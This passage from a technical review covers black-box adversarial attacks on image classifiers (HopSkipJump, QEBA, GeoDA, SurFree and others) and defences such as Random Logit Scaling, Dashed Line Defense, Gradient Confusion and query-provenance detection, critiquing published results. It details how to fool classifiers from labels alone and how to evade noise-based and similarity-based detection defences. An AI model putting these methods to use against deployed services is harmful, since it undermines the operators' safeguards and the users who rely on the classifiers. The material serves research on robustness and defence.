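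Labels cannot determine the gradient's length, because doubling every logit doubles the gradient of the logit margin without changing any label. An attack that sets its own step size does not need the length. The estimate is also for the gradient at the boundary point, and the gradient at the original input may have a different direction.

### The running example with eight labels

The origin lies on the boundary of the running example. Take eight unit vectors $u_i$ at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, with $h = 0.1$. The probes at 0°, 45°, 270° and 315° get class 1, and the other four get class 2. Counting class 1 as $\phi_i = +1$ and class 2 as $\phi_i = -1$, the average of the signed directions is

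$$\hat g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \phi_i u_i \approx (0.604, -0.250)$$

This vector points at $-22.5°$ and the true gradient points at $-33.7°$, so their cosine similarity is 0.98. The labels are consistent with any angle between $-45°$ and $0°$, and the average gives the middle of that range. When the model returned scores, four queries gave an estimate of $-33.8°$.

The gradient of a least-squares fit to the same eight labels has the same direction. Its length is inversely proportional to $h$, so it does not measure how fast the score changes.

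### One round of HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, turned this average into an attack that looks for the nearest input with a wrong label. It starts from any input with such a label, such as a photograph of the target class or the original image $x^*$ blended with enough noise. Each round then has four steps:

1. Find the boundary by bisection. Query the midpoint between $x^*$ and the wrongly labelled point, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Call the wrongly labelled end of the final segment $x_t$.
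2. Query $x_t + h u_i$ for $k$ random unit vectors $u_i$.
3. Average the directions, counting those that lead to the wrong label as positive and the rest as negative.
4. Move along the average by $\|x_t - x^*\|/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, halving the step until the new point has the wrong label.

The next round's bisection brings the point back to the boundary, usually closer to $x^*$. The same search also works on structured data, where *Boundary on the Table* (2025) widens a search radius until the label changes, then bisects between the last unchanged point and the first changed one.

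In the running example, suppose the original input is $(0.2, 0)$, in class 1, and the first bisection ends at the origin, 0.2 away. The eight labels give the unit direction $(-0.924, 0.383)$ towards class 2. A step of 0.2 from the origin in this direction leads to $(-0.185, 0.077)$, and bisection from there towards the original input ends at about $(0.023, 0.035)$. This reduces the distance from the original input from 0.2 to 0.180. A step along the exact perpendicular would have reduced it to 0.174, and the closest boundary point is 0.167 away.

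Chen and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to a point where the line from $x^*$ meets the boundary at a right angle. The proof assumes exact gradients, and such a point may be closest to $x^*$ only among nearby boundary points.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates, their tolerance requires about 26 queries per bisection. The number of probes is $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, so 1,000 queries cover about five rounds and 20,000 cover about forty. They ran the attack against a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images and measured the median Euclidean distance from the original:

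| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| Opt, any wrong label | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

Boundary Attack takes random steps near the boundary and discards those where the model no longer returns the wrong label, while HopSkipJump also uses the information from those steps. HopSkipJump's final distance of 0.84 corresponds to about half a brightness level per coordinate, so rounding the result to save it as an ordinary image file could undo much of the change.

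The method doesn't require a differentiable model. Chen and colleagues tested it on a random forest that first turned every pixel of a digit image black or white. With the cut-off at half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. A forest's boundary consists of flat faces, each at a right angle to one axis, so the estimated perpendicular to the boundary can only describe the faces' average orientation near the point.

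### Where the estimate goes wrong

HopSkipJump's basic estimator is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi(x_t + h u_i)\, u_i$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ for the wrong label and $-1$ otherwise. Chen and colleagues separate its error into random error, bias from the sampling radius, and bias from missing the boundary.

The random error comes from having few directions. Each signed direction has a positive component along the perpendicular, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ on average, while the sideways components cancel slowly. The typical cosine similarity works out as

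$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{2k}{2k + \pi d}}$$

Once on the boundary, an attacker who sees only the sign of each slope therefore needs only $\pi/2$, or about 1.6, times as many directions to match the accuracy of averaging exact slopes. High dimension reduces the accuracy of both estimates equally, and 100 probes of an image with 150,528 coordinates give a cosine of only 0.02 with the true gradient.

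Curvature adds a bias, because a probe close to the tangent plane can fall on the unexpected side of a curved boundary. If the margin's gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\cos \angle\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat g], \nabla m(x_t)\right) \ge 1 - \frac{9L^2h^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla m(x_t)\|^2}$$

The bound stays the same as $d$ grows only if $h$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, so $h$ is set to the current distance from $x^*$ divided by $d$. This is probably stricter than necessary, since the proof assumes that the label of every probe near the tangent plane makes the estimate worse.

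The remaining bias arises because bisection stops slightly off the boundary. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has a component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ perpendicular to the boundary, so a probe of length $h$ typically moves $h/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary or away from it. If $x_t$ is several times farther than $h/\sqrt{d}$ from the boundary, almost every probe gets the same label. HopSkipJump's tolerance keeps $x_t$ within about $h/\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary, and roughly 16% of the probes still cross at that maximum distance.

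When the labels are uneven, subtracting their mean $\bar\phi$ reduces the random error:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\phi(x_t + h u_i) - \bar\phi\right) u_i$$

If all the labels agree, the estimate with the mean subtracted is zero, whereas the basic estimate is an average of random directions. On a CIFAR-10 network, subtracting the mean raised the cosine similarity, mostly when the radius was badly chosen. Of five radii ranging from 0.01 to 100 times the recommended value, the recommended value did best on average.

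The published radius is tiny on large images. At a distance of 10 from the original, $h$ is about 0.00007, and a typical coordinate moves by $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, about 23,000 times less than one brightness level. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would receive nearly the same image every time. Attacking such a service requires a much larger radius, which increases the error from curvature. Bisection also assumes that repeating a query gives the same label, since one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose labels vary at random.

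### QEBA: probing in fewer dimensions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, kept HopSkipJump's rounds but drew the random directions from a subspace with $n$ dimensions. If a share $\rho$ of the gradient's length lies in the subspace and the $k$ directions are perpendicular, they prove that the expected cosine similarity approaches

$$c_n\, \rho\, \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as the radius shrinks, where $c_n$ is about 0.8 for large $n$. A randomly chosen subspace has $\rho \approx \sqrt{n/d}$ and brings no gain, so the subspace has to suit the gradient.

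They tried three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. One consisted of small images enlarged by interpolation, another of low-frequency patterns, and the last of principal components of gradients from five other networks. They report $\rho = 0.5$ and, with 100 probes, a cosine that rises from about 0.02 to about 0.06, although their own formula gives only 0.04.

The experiments used 50 pairs of ImageNet images and a ResNet-18, and the attack had to produce a chosen label. The table shows how many attacks came within a mean squared error of 0.001, or a Euclidean distance of about 12:

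| Queries | HopSkipJump | Enlarged images | Low frequencies | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

QEBA needed somewhat more than half as many queries as HopSkipJump for similar success. The cosine grows with the square root of the number of probes, so doubling the cosine should reduce the probes needed to a quarter. The actual reduction was smaller, so the estimate was evidently not the only thing limiting the attack. Principal components did no better than the simpler subspaces, although they required other networks and 280,000 images.

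Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, using one pair of images for each. Because the services received images with whole-number brightness levels, the researchers averaged the displacements after rounding instead of the intended ones. This corrects the directions but doesn't help if $h$ is so small that every probe rounds to the same image.

### GeoDA: treating the boundary as a plane

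*GeoDA* (2020) is based on the observation that a deep network's decision boundary usually has a small mean curvature near ordinary images, so the attack treats the boundary there as a plane. The closest point on a plane lies along the perpendicular, so the attack estimates the perpendicular at a boundary point and searches from the original image in that direction. In the running example, the same eight labels lead to a boundary point 0.170 away, compared with 0.180 after the HopSkipJump round.

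The approach depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimate. If the boundary is flat and the estimate has a cosine similarity of $c$ to the true perpendicular, the search reaches the boundary at $1/c$ times the shortest distance. A cosine of 0.02 would make the change 50 times too large. GeoDA therefore samples from a low-frequency subspace and gives later estimates more probes. With the default settings, the subspace has 5,625 dimensions and each estimate gets about 41% more probes than the one before. Even so, 1,000 probes typically give a cosine of 0.32 to the part of the gradient inside the subspace. According to *CGBA* (2023), GeoDA is also less effective when the boundary is sufficiently curved.

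### Are the probes a waste of queries?

While HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA probe the boundary, the altered image gets no closer to the original. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021) object that this probing uses many queries, and point to long plateaus in the plots of distance against queries. Their attack uses no queries for a separate gradient estimate.

SurFree picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original image to the current boundary point, and searches the plane that contains both. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the closest point on it lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the boundary point. The attack tries up to six points on the circle, three on each side. If the model mislabels one, the distance to the original is immediately multiplied by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle at the original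 image, and bisection over the angle then refines the point. In the running example, a single trial at 30° on the correct side reaches $(0.05, 0.087)$, which is 0.173 from the original. This is closer than a full HopSkipJump round gets, although in two dimensions there is only one direction to choose.

Maho and colleagues compared the four attacks on 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18, with the same starting point for each. Success means any wrong label within a Euclidean distance of 10:

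| Measure | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 500 queries | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| Success at 1,000 queries | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| Success at 2,000 queries | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| Mean distance at 10,000 queries | 3.48 | 4.63 | 2.09 | 2.72 |

The objection holds for small query budgets. But QEBA overtakes SurFree at around 3,750 queries, so the probes help an attacker who can make more queries than that.

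Part of SurFree's early lead comes from its choice of directions, which it draws from frequency patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shapes to the image. When it drew them in raw pixels instead, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2 rather than 10.2. With patterns that span the whole image, as in QEBA and GeoDA, its lead lasted only about 800 queries. But on handwritten digits, SurFree worked in raw pixels and stayed ahead for about 5,000 queries, so that result is better evidence for the objection.

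SurFree also estimates the perpendicular, though Maho and colleagues describe it as free of gradient estimates. On a flat boundary, their equations imply that the line from the original image to the current boundary point is the projection of the perpendicular onto the directions tried so far, which is what a minimum-norm fit would return. SurFree uses several queries to find each direction's contribution, whereas HopSkipJump uses one noisy label per direction. At the start the line is nearly random, so one good direction can turn it far. Later each direction turns it only slightly, which probably explains why QEBA catches up.

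### Label-only attacks since SurFree

CGBA combines the two approaches by estimating the perpendicular from signed probes, then using it to choose the plane for a search along a semicircle. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) keeps the signed average but draws the random vectors in a latent space of compressed descriptions from which a model constructs images. Like QEBA, its method relies on a smaller space containing the useful directions.

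*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) repeats the complaint that estimating the perpendicular takes many queries, and contrasts it with attacks that minimise the distance to the boundary along a ray:

$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : \text{the label at } x^* + rv \text{ is wrong}\}$$

Bisection computes a value of $g$ from labels. Since $g$ usually varies smoothly with the direction $v$, ordinary finite differences work again. Opt uses this approach, which requires a bisection for every value. Its successor, Sign-OPT, only checks whether a slightly different direction gives a smaller $g$, which takes one query in the new direction at the old distance. The queried point is close to the current boundary point, so the query is another signed probe of the tangent plane.

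Some attacks don't estimate gradients. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), RayS uses a hierarchical search instead, but it works only when the limit is per pixel and any wrong label will do. The same paper describes SQBA, which combines HopSkipJump's estimate with a substitute model's gradient. *GuidedRay* (2026) lists boundary estimation, direction optimisation and geometric search as the main ways to improve a starting point, so no single approach has replaced the others. SurFree remains a standard choice when few queries are allowed, which is why *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) selected it.

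A ranked list of the top $k$ labels contains more information than one label, even without scores. The list changes at each boundary where two of its classes swap places. On each of these boundaries, the same signed average gives the direction in which the difference between the two classes' scores grows fastest. Some of these boundaries may be much closer to the original image than the one where the top label changes.

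If the classifier returns scores, boundary methods can use them to find a better starting point. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a score-based attack on the top $K$ labels, follows an estimated gradient to its first boundary point. Label-only attacks instead find that point by moving in a random direction or bisecting towards an image of the target class. In a test with 100 adversarial examples against a ResNet-50, using the estimated gradient substantially reduced the median size of the change to the input, both when any wrong label would do and when the attack targeted a chosen label.

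## Defences that corrupt or detect the fit

Some defences hide a classifier's gradient without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose the classifier in the running example rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.05 before computing its score. This barely moves the decision boundary, but it makes the score constant on small squares, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere and a white-box PGD attack has no direction to follow. A central difference at the origin with $h = 0.1$ still gives 0.744 for the first component, because both query points are multiples of 0.05 and rounding doesn't change them.

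Researchers call this gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on it. They broke six completely and the seventh partly. That year, Uesato and colleagues attacked several defended networks with simultaneous perturbation, which uses only a network's outputs, and brought the accuracy of some close to zero. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make a similar point about black-box models in *Dashed Line Defense*, saying that defenders still tend to assume an attacker who doesn't adapt.

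To stop an attacker from estimating the gradient numerically, a service has to interfere with its answers. It can add noise to them, distort them systematically, or refuse to answer when it detects the cluster of queries that a local fit requires. Adversarial examples still exist under all of these defences, which aim only to make finding them require more queries than the attacker can send. Defences that leave every predicted label unchanged do nothing against attacks that use only the labels.

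### Adding noise

Random Noise Defense, which Qin, Fan and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds Gaussian noise to every input before classifying it. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\nu$ per coordinate and $f$ is nearly linear nearby, each answer is off by about $\nu\|\nabla f\|$. For a mirrored pair along a Gaussian direction, the true slope is typically about $\|\nabla f\|$, and the noise in the measured slope has a standard deviation of

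$$\frac{\nu\,\|\nabla f\|}{\sqrt{2}\,h}$$

With $\nu = 0.01$ and $h = 0.001$, as in the original NES attack, the noise is about seven times the slope, so a random-direction average needs about 51 times as many directions to reach the same cosine similarity. At $h = 0.01$, the noise is 0.7 times the slope, and the attacker needs 1.5 times as many directions. The defence therefore works mainly by forcing the attacker to use a larger radius, which increases the curvature error.

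Averaging the answers to repeated queries also weakens a defence that adds random noise to the input. The average converges to the mean score over a neighbourhood of radius $\nu$ around the input. The gradient of that mean is a smoothed gradient, which may be as useful to an attacker as the gradient at the input itself.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares this defence with one that adds noise to the logits, one that adds noise to the network's intermediate features, and the paper's own method, RLS, which multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor $m$. RLS draws a new $m$ for every query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. Multiplying by $m$ preserves the order of the logits, so RLS never changes the predicted label, while the other three defences sometimes do and lose some accuracy as a result.

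In the running example, the input $(0.2, 0)$ has a logit gap of 0.64 and a class 1 probability of 0.655. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the classifier may return anything from 0.579 to 0.998. A step to $(0.1, -0.1)$ lowers the true probability to 0.625, but the classifier may return anything from 0.563 to 0.994 at that point. If the attacker queries each point once, the value returned at the second point is lower than the value at the first only 61% of the time.

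Dashtbani and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, with a per-pixel limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The SignHunter attack recovers only the signs of the gradient. The attack percentages are success rates.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on inputs ($\nu = 0.01$) | 0.78% | 96.31% | 46.64% | 89.84% | 73.72% |
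| Noise on logits | 0.44% | 87.41% | 51.10% | 66.19% | 43.12% |
| Noise on features | 0.64% | 84.90% | 57.48% | 70.94% | 45.12% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.36% | 25.73% | 59.85% | 18.83% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.03% | 1.56% | 43.05% | 17.85% |

NES holds up best, probably because each of its estimates averages 30 samples, which removes much of the noise. The bandit attack instead updates its guess after every pair of queries.

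Square Attack can stall for a different reason, because it keeps only changes that lower the loss. An unusually small $m$ can produce a misleadingly low loss that later, genuine improvements rarely beat. With the wider range of $m$, its successful runs averaged only 92 of the 10,000 allowed queries, so most runs either succeeded early or failed.

Dashtbani and colleagues report that doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the success rate against RLS by only about 2 percentage points, and take this as a sign of genuine robustness. Their averaging tests suggest otherwise. When Square Attack averaged 10 answers at each point, its success rate rose from 40% to 55% for the narrow range of $m$ and from 36% to 43% for the wide one. With 100 answers at each point, on a different set of images, it reached 74% and 73%. At 100 queries per point, the 10,000-query budget allows only 100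 steps, so a larger budget would probably raise these rates further. The small gain from doubling the budget shows that an attack gets stuck if it ignores the defence. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but argue that the extra queries make the attack expensive and easier to detect.

An attacker may not need averaging. RLS multiplies every difference between two logits by the same $m$, so the ratios between these differences don't change. With three or more classes, a single unrounded answer therefore still reveals those ratios exactly. The averaging tests don't measure how much an attacker could gain from this.

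RLS makes confidence scores less reliable for honest users. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and 4.5% with the wide one. Adding noise to the inputs raised it only to 3.0%. Dashtbani and colleagues recommend RLS for services whose users mainly need the label.

### Reversing the slope

Averaging removes random noise but not a deterministic distortion. AAA (short for Adversarial Attack on Attackers, 2022) changes the logits so that the returned margin falls where the true margin rises. According to Fu and colleagues, the simplest version replaces the true margin $M$ with

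$$\tilde M = 2\left\lfloor \frac{M}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - M$$

where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. Within each interval of length $\tau$, the returned slope is exactly the negative of the true one. At the end of the interval the returned margin jumps up by $2\tau$, so over longer distances it still follows the true margin.

An attacker who knows this can change the sign of the estimate. A second version of AAA therefore adds a sine wave to the margin. With the default settings, the slope is reversed over about 43% of each interval and has the correct sign over the rest.

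This version also has a weakness, which attacks in two of the 2026 papers exploit in nearly the same way. When an attack stops making progress in moving the returned margin one way, it reverses direction, and it switches back when it stalls again. Dashtbani and colleagues found that this raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 45.80% to 81.42%, but also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946. In Fu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with a RegNet network, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

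Dashed Line Defense (DLD) is Fu and colleagues' replacement. It divides each interval of length $\tau$ into narrow strips and alternates between two formulas. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval and $s$ is the margin's position in it, from 0 to 1, the returned margin is

$$\tilde M = b + \tau\left(c + (1-c)s\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde M = b + \tau c(1 - s)$$

depending on the strip. With the recommended $c = 0.3$, the slope is 0.7 times the true one in half the strips and $-0.3$ times the true one in the others. The returned margin jumps wherever two strips meet.

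For the running example, the table shows central-difference estimates of the logit margin's slope at $(0.2, 0)$ along the first axis, with $\tau = 1$ and ten strips. The true slope is 3.4.

| $h$ | Slope without a defence | Slope with AAA, simplest version | Slope with DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | −3.4 | −1.0 |
| 0.015 | 3.4 | −3.4 | −20.7 |
| 0.02 | 3.4 | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | −3.4 | −1.0 |
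| 0.1 | 3.4 | −3.4 | 2.4 |

With DLD, the sign depends on which strips the two query points fall in, and the attacker can't tell which strips those are. A search that moves downhill gets trapped for the same reason. Once it accepts a point in a strip with a reversed slope, every small improvement within that strip appears to make the result worse.

A fit to many points spread over many strips could still recover the direction. The jumps average out, and the expected slope within an interval is $0.5 \times 0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.2$ times the true slope, with the correct sign. The jumps add noise of up to $\tau/2$, so the fit would need many queries. Fu and colleagues didn't test this because they used only versions of Square Attack, which they chose as the strongest attack available.

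They attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with a per-pixel limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. One modified attack reversed direction when it stalled, another accepted a worse candidate with a fixed probability, and a third used simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less and less often as the attack goes on. These are the shares of images that a WideResNet still classified correctly:

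| Attack | No defence | Noise on inputs ($\nu = 0.01$) | AAA, simplest version | AAA with sine wave | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Square Attack | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing direction | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting some worse candidates | 36.4% | 52.8% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

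DLD's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, is well above the lowest for each of the other defences. Fu and colleagues call this result a Nash equilibrium, in which attacker and defender both play their best strategies. But it was measured against simulated annealing, an attack so weak that the undefended network kept 58.1% accuracy. The attacker's strategy was only the best of four, and a stronger adaptive attack would probably push the accuracy lower.

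Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the standard attack's success, for a version of DLD that picks one of the two formulas at random. If the margin starts at $\tau$ or more and no step changes it by more than $\epsilon$, the probability of success is at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the formula with the correct slope. For $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is about 3%. In the experiment, the standard attack succeeded on 27.7% of the images, so the assumptions can't have held for many of them with numbers like these.

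With the default $\tau$ of 6, measured in logits, DLD can badly distort a confident prediction. If the top logit exceeds the next by 5.9, the top class is 365 times as likely as its rival, but DLD returns a margin of 0.03, which makes the two look almost equally likely. The label is still right, but the score would mislead a user who relies on it to decide which cases need a human check. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the distortion but also weakens the defence.

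### Gradient Confusion

AAA and DLD change the margin without accounting for how it depends on the input. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use the network's own gradients to choose the distortion. Their method aims to return scores close to the true ones but with a gradient that points in a different direction.

Let $f$ be the gap between the two largest probabilities, $\tilde f$ the same gap in the returned scores, and $J$ the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits with respect to the input. By the chain rule, the true gradient is $J\,\nabla_z f$, where $\nabla_z$ means the gradient with respect to the logits. The defence proceeds as follows:

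1. Compute $J$ and $\nabla_z f$ for the query.
2. Calculate the target $-J^\top J\,\nabla_z f$. Of all vectors of the same length, this is the choice of $\nabla_z \tilde f$ that makes the inner product between the true gradient and $J\,\nabla_z \tilde f$ most negative.
3. Search for a probability vector whose $\nabla_z \tilde f$ is as close to this direction as possible, while the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most 0.5.
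4. Rescale the result so that it sums to 1. If the top class has changed, adjust the scores to restore it.

For ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

Step 2 is an approximation that treats the returned scores as if they came from logits with the same $J$ as the true ones, because the two sets of scores are close. But two functions can have similar values and very different slopes, and the defence depends on this. A finite difference measures how the returned scores change from one query to the next, including any change in the solution found in step 3, so it may differ from the slope the defence was designed to expose. Javeri and colleagues justify the approximation empirically.

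They tested the method on 1,000 images from each dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image, and counted an attack as successful if it produced any wrong label. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The BruSLe attack changes only a few pixels.

| Attack and limit | No defence | Noise on inputs | Noise on logits | RLS | AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
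| Bandits, Euclidean | 82.68% | 11.63% | 12.53% | 4.15% | 3.33% | 0.94% |
| Bandits, per pixel | 98.03% | 41.47% | 47.70% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% |
| Square Attack, Euclidean | 87.76% | 24.92% | 20.98% | 12.76% | 9.77% | 4.15% |
| Square Attack, per pixel | 99.38% | 80.52% | 64.09% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| SignHunter, per pixel | 98.97% | 66.49% | 38.83% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| BruSLe, number of pixels | 79.78% | 82.90% | 68.60% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% |

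Attacks succeeded least often against Gradient Confusion in every row except the bandit attack with a per-pixel limit, where RLS did slightly better. Gradient Confusion did not change the accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet with a vision transformer (ViT), AAA did better than Gradient Confusion against three of the five attacks. Square Attack with a per-pixel limit succeeded 97.90% of the time without a defence, 33.83% with Gradient Confusion and 26.74% with AAA.

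Misleading slopes may not explain these results. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the exposed and true gradients during Square Attack. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it averaged about 25° to 28°. An attacker who steps 27° away from the true gradient still gets 89% of the greatest possible change. On ten ImageNet images, the mean angles ranged from 24° to 84°, with many around 50°. All are below 90°, so the exposed direction would still lead towards a wrong label on average, but more slowly. If the researchers calculated the angles with the approximation in step 2, an attacker could measure different slopes.

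Random search also tolerates a misleading slope fairly well. One of the paper's theorems gives a lower bound on the probability that a trial step appears to help when it hurts, or the reverse. For very small steps, the bound is the angle divided by 180°, or 15% at 27°. It is weaker for larger steps, because the theorem subtracts a term proportional to the step size times the number of input coordinates. An error rate of 15% hardly accounts for a fall in Square Attack's success from 87.76% to 4.15%.

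The query counts suggest another explanation. Successful Square attacks in that test averaged 466 queries without the defence and 21 with it. As with RLS, the attack seems to either succeed almost at once or get stuck, perhaps because one misleadingly low score blocks later improvements. An attacker might be able to fix that without recovering the true gradient. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't establish the cause.

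Their theorem about gradient-estimation attacks gives little support either. It gives an upper bound on the gradient's size along the attacker's path and shows that the defence can raise that bound, but a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the attack progresses more slowly. The theorem also covers a service that returns the true score with probability $p$, and the bound becomes infinite at $p = 0$, which is the case for the actual defence. Fu and colleagues make a similar objection to the analysis behind Random Noise Defense, which also gives upper bounds where lower bounds were needed.

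The tests against attackers who know about the defence used the ViT and two modified versions of Square Attack. One averages ten answers to each query, and the other reverses direction when it stalls.

| Defence | Success when averaging ten answers | Success when reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| RLS | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Javeri and colleagues take the higher figure in each row as the worst case, which puts Gradient Confusion first with 30.12%. But plain Square Attack, which makes no allowance for the defence, had already succeeded on 33.83% of the images, so the adaptive tests did not find the worst case. This assumes that the adaptive tests used the per-pixel limit, which the paper doesn't state for this experiment. The Euclidean limit is very unlikely, because plain Square Attack succeeded on only 12.38% of images under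 it. Averaging ten identical answers from a deterministic defence adds no information and uses ten times as many queries, so it couldn't have raised that figure to 24.04%.

Gradient Confusion's worst case, 33.83%, is still better than RLS at 36.19%, but a difference of about two percentage points on 1,000 images could be due to chance. More importantly, averaging is a test for random defences and reversing direction was designed for AAA, so neither was designed for Gradient Confusion.

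The defence also distorts the scores more than the other defences do. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.11 for noise on inputs, 0.26 for noise on logits, 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for RLS. The 0.58 average is above the intended limit of 0.5, presumably because step 4 comes after the search. Gradient Confusion needs access to the network's gradients, so unlike RLS and DLD it can't be added to a model whose owner has only the outputs. It makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

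### Comparing the 2026 claims

Each of the three papers reports that its own defence beats earlier ones, but their tests differ too much to rank the defences. Javeri and colleagues tested RLS only with $m$ between 0.5 and 10. In Dashtbani and colleagues' own experiments, Square Attack succeeded 59.85% of the time with that range, but only 43.05% of the time when $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 1,000. Javeri and colleagues report a still lower success rate of 30.71% against Gradient Confusion on the same kind of network, though their attacks had a tenth of the query budget.

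Dashtbani and colleagues say that RLS outperforms AAA even without an adaptive attack, but this sometimes depends on the choice of range. For Square Attack on the ResNet-18, only the wide range outperforms AAA, at 43.05% compared with 45.80%. With SignHunter, both ranges easily beat AAA's 32.61%.

The two papers also report different findings on distortion. Dashtbani and colleagues found that RLS with the narrow range changed CIFAR-10 scores less on average than the other noise defences, while Javeri and colleagues found that it changed ImageNet scores more than noise on the inputs or the logits did. Both could be right, since the datasets and the measures of distance differ. Sadeghzadeh is an author of both papers.

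AAA's weakness is the best-supported result. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both found that reversing direction defeats much of the defence, and the test on the ViT supports this. These papers contain no such cross-check for DLD. Fu et al. left RLS out of their comparison, and Javeri et al. left out DLD.

### Detecting the cluster of queries

A local linear fit requires many almost identical inputs, which most honest users have no reason to send. Stateful defences use this difference. Two earlier systems, BlackLight and PIHA, compare each new query with the stored history and reject it if it is too similar to a previous one.

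*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a strategy called OARS for evading defences that reject similar queries. The attacker uses the rejections to learn how different two queries must be, then adjusts the size and direction of the changes so that each query just passes. An attacker fitting a slope must therefore sample over a larger radius, which increases the curvature error, but the increase is often tolerable. OARS succeeded in 77.63% of attacks on BlackLight and 87.72% of attacks on PIHA.

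Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) looks at the pattern of the whole sequence instead of one pair of queries:

1. Convert each query into a fixed number of hash values that change little when the image changes slightly.
2. Link the query to the most similar earlier one, if they share enough hash values. The weight of the link is the share of values in common.
3. Add up the weights in each connected group of queries and use a statistical test for outliers to pick out groups with unusually high totals.
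4. Pass those groups to a small neural network trained to distinguish the shape of an attack from a chance cluster.

Fitting the local model produces a star of query points centred on the input. After the attacker takes a step, the next estimate forms another star, linked to the first. Changing the distance between points doesn't remove this structure, and Li and colleagues report that OARS succeeded in only 4.08% of attacks on QPA. The attackers in their study can switch accounts at almost no cost, so the system has to compare queries from all users.

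In tests with six non-adaptive attacks on four image datasets, QPA's detection coverage averaged 96%, compared with 71% for BlackLight and 77% for PIHA. The difference was largest for SurFree, the label-only attack that makes no separate gradient estimate. On ImageNet, QPA's coverage of SurFree was 99%, while that of the two older systems was 5% and 6%. QPA's coverage was lowest on CIFAR-10, at 76% for QEBA and 81% for SurFree.

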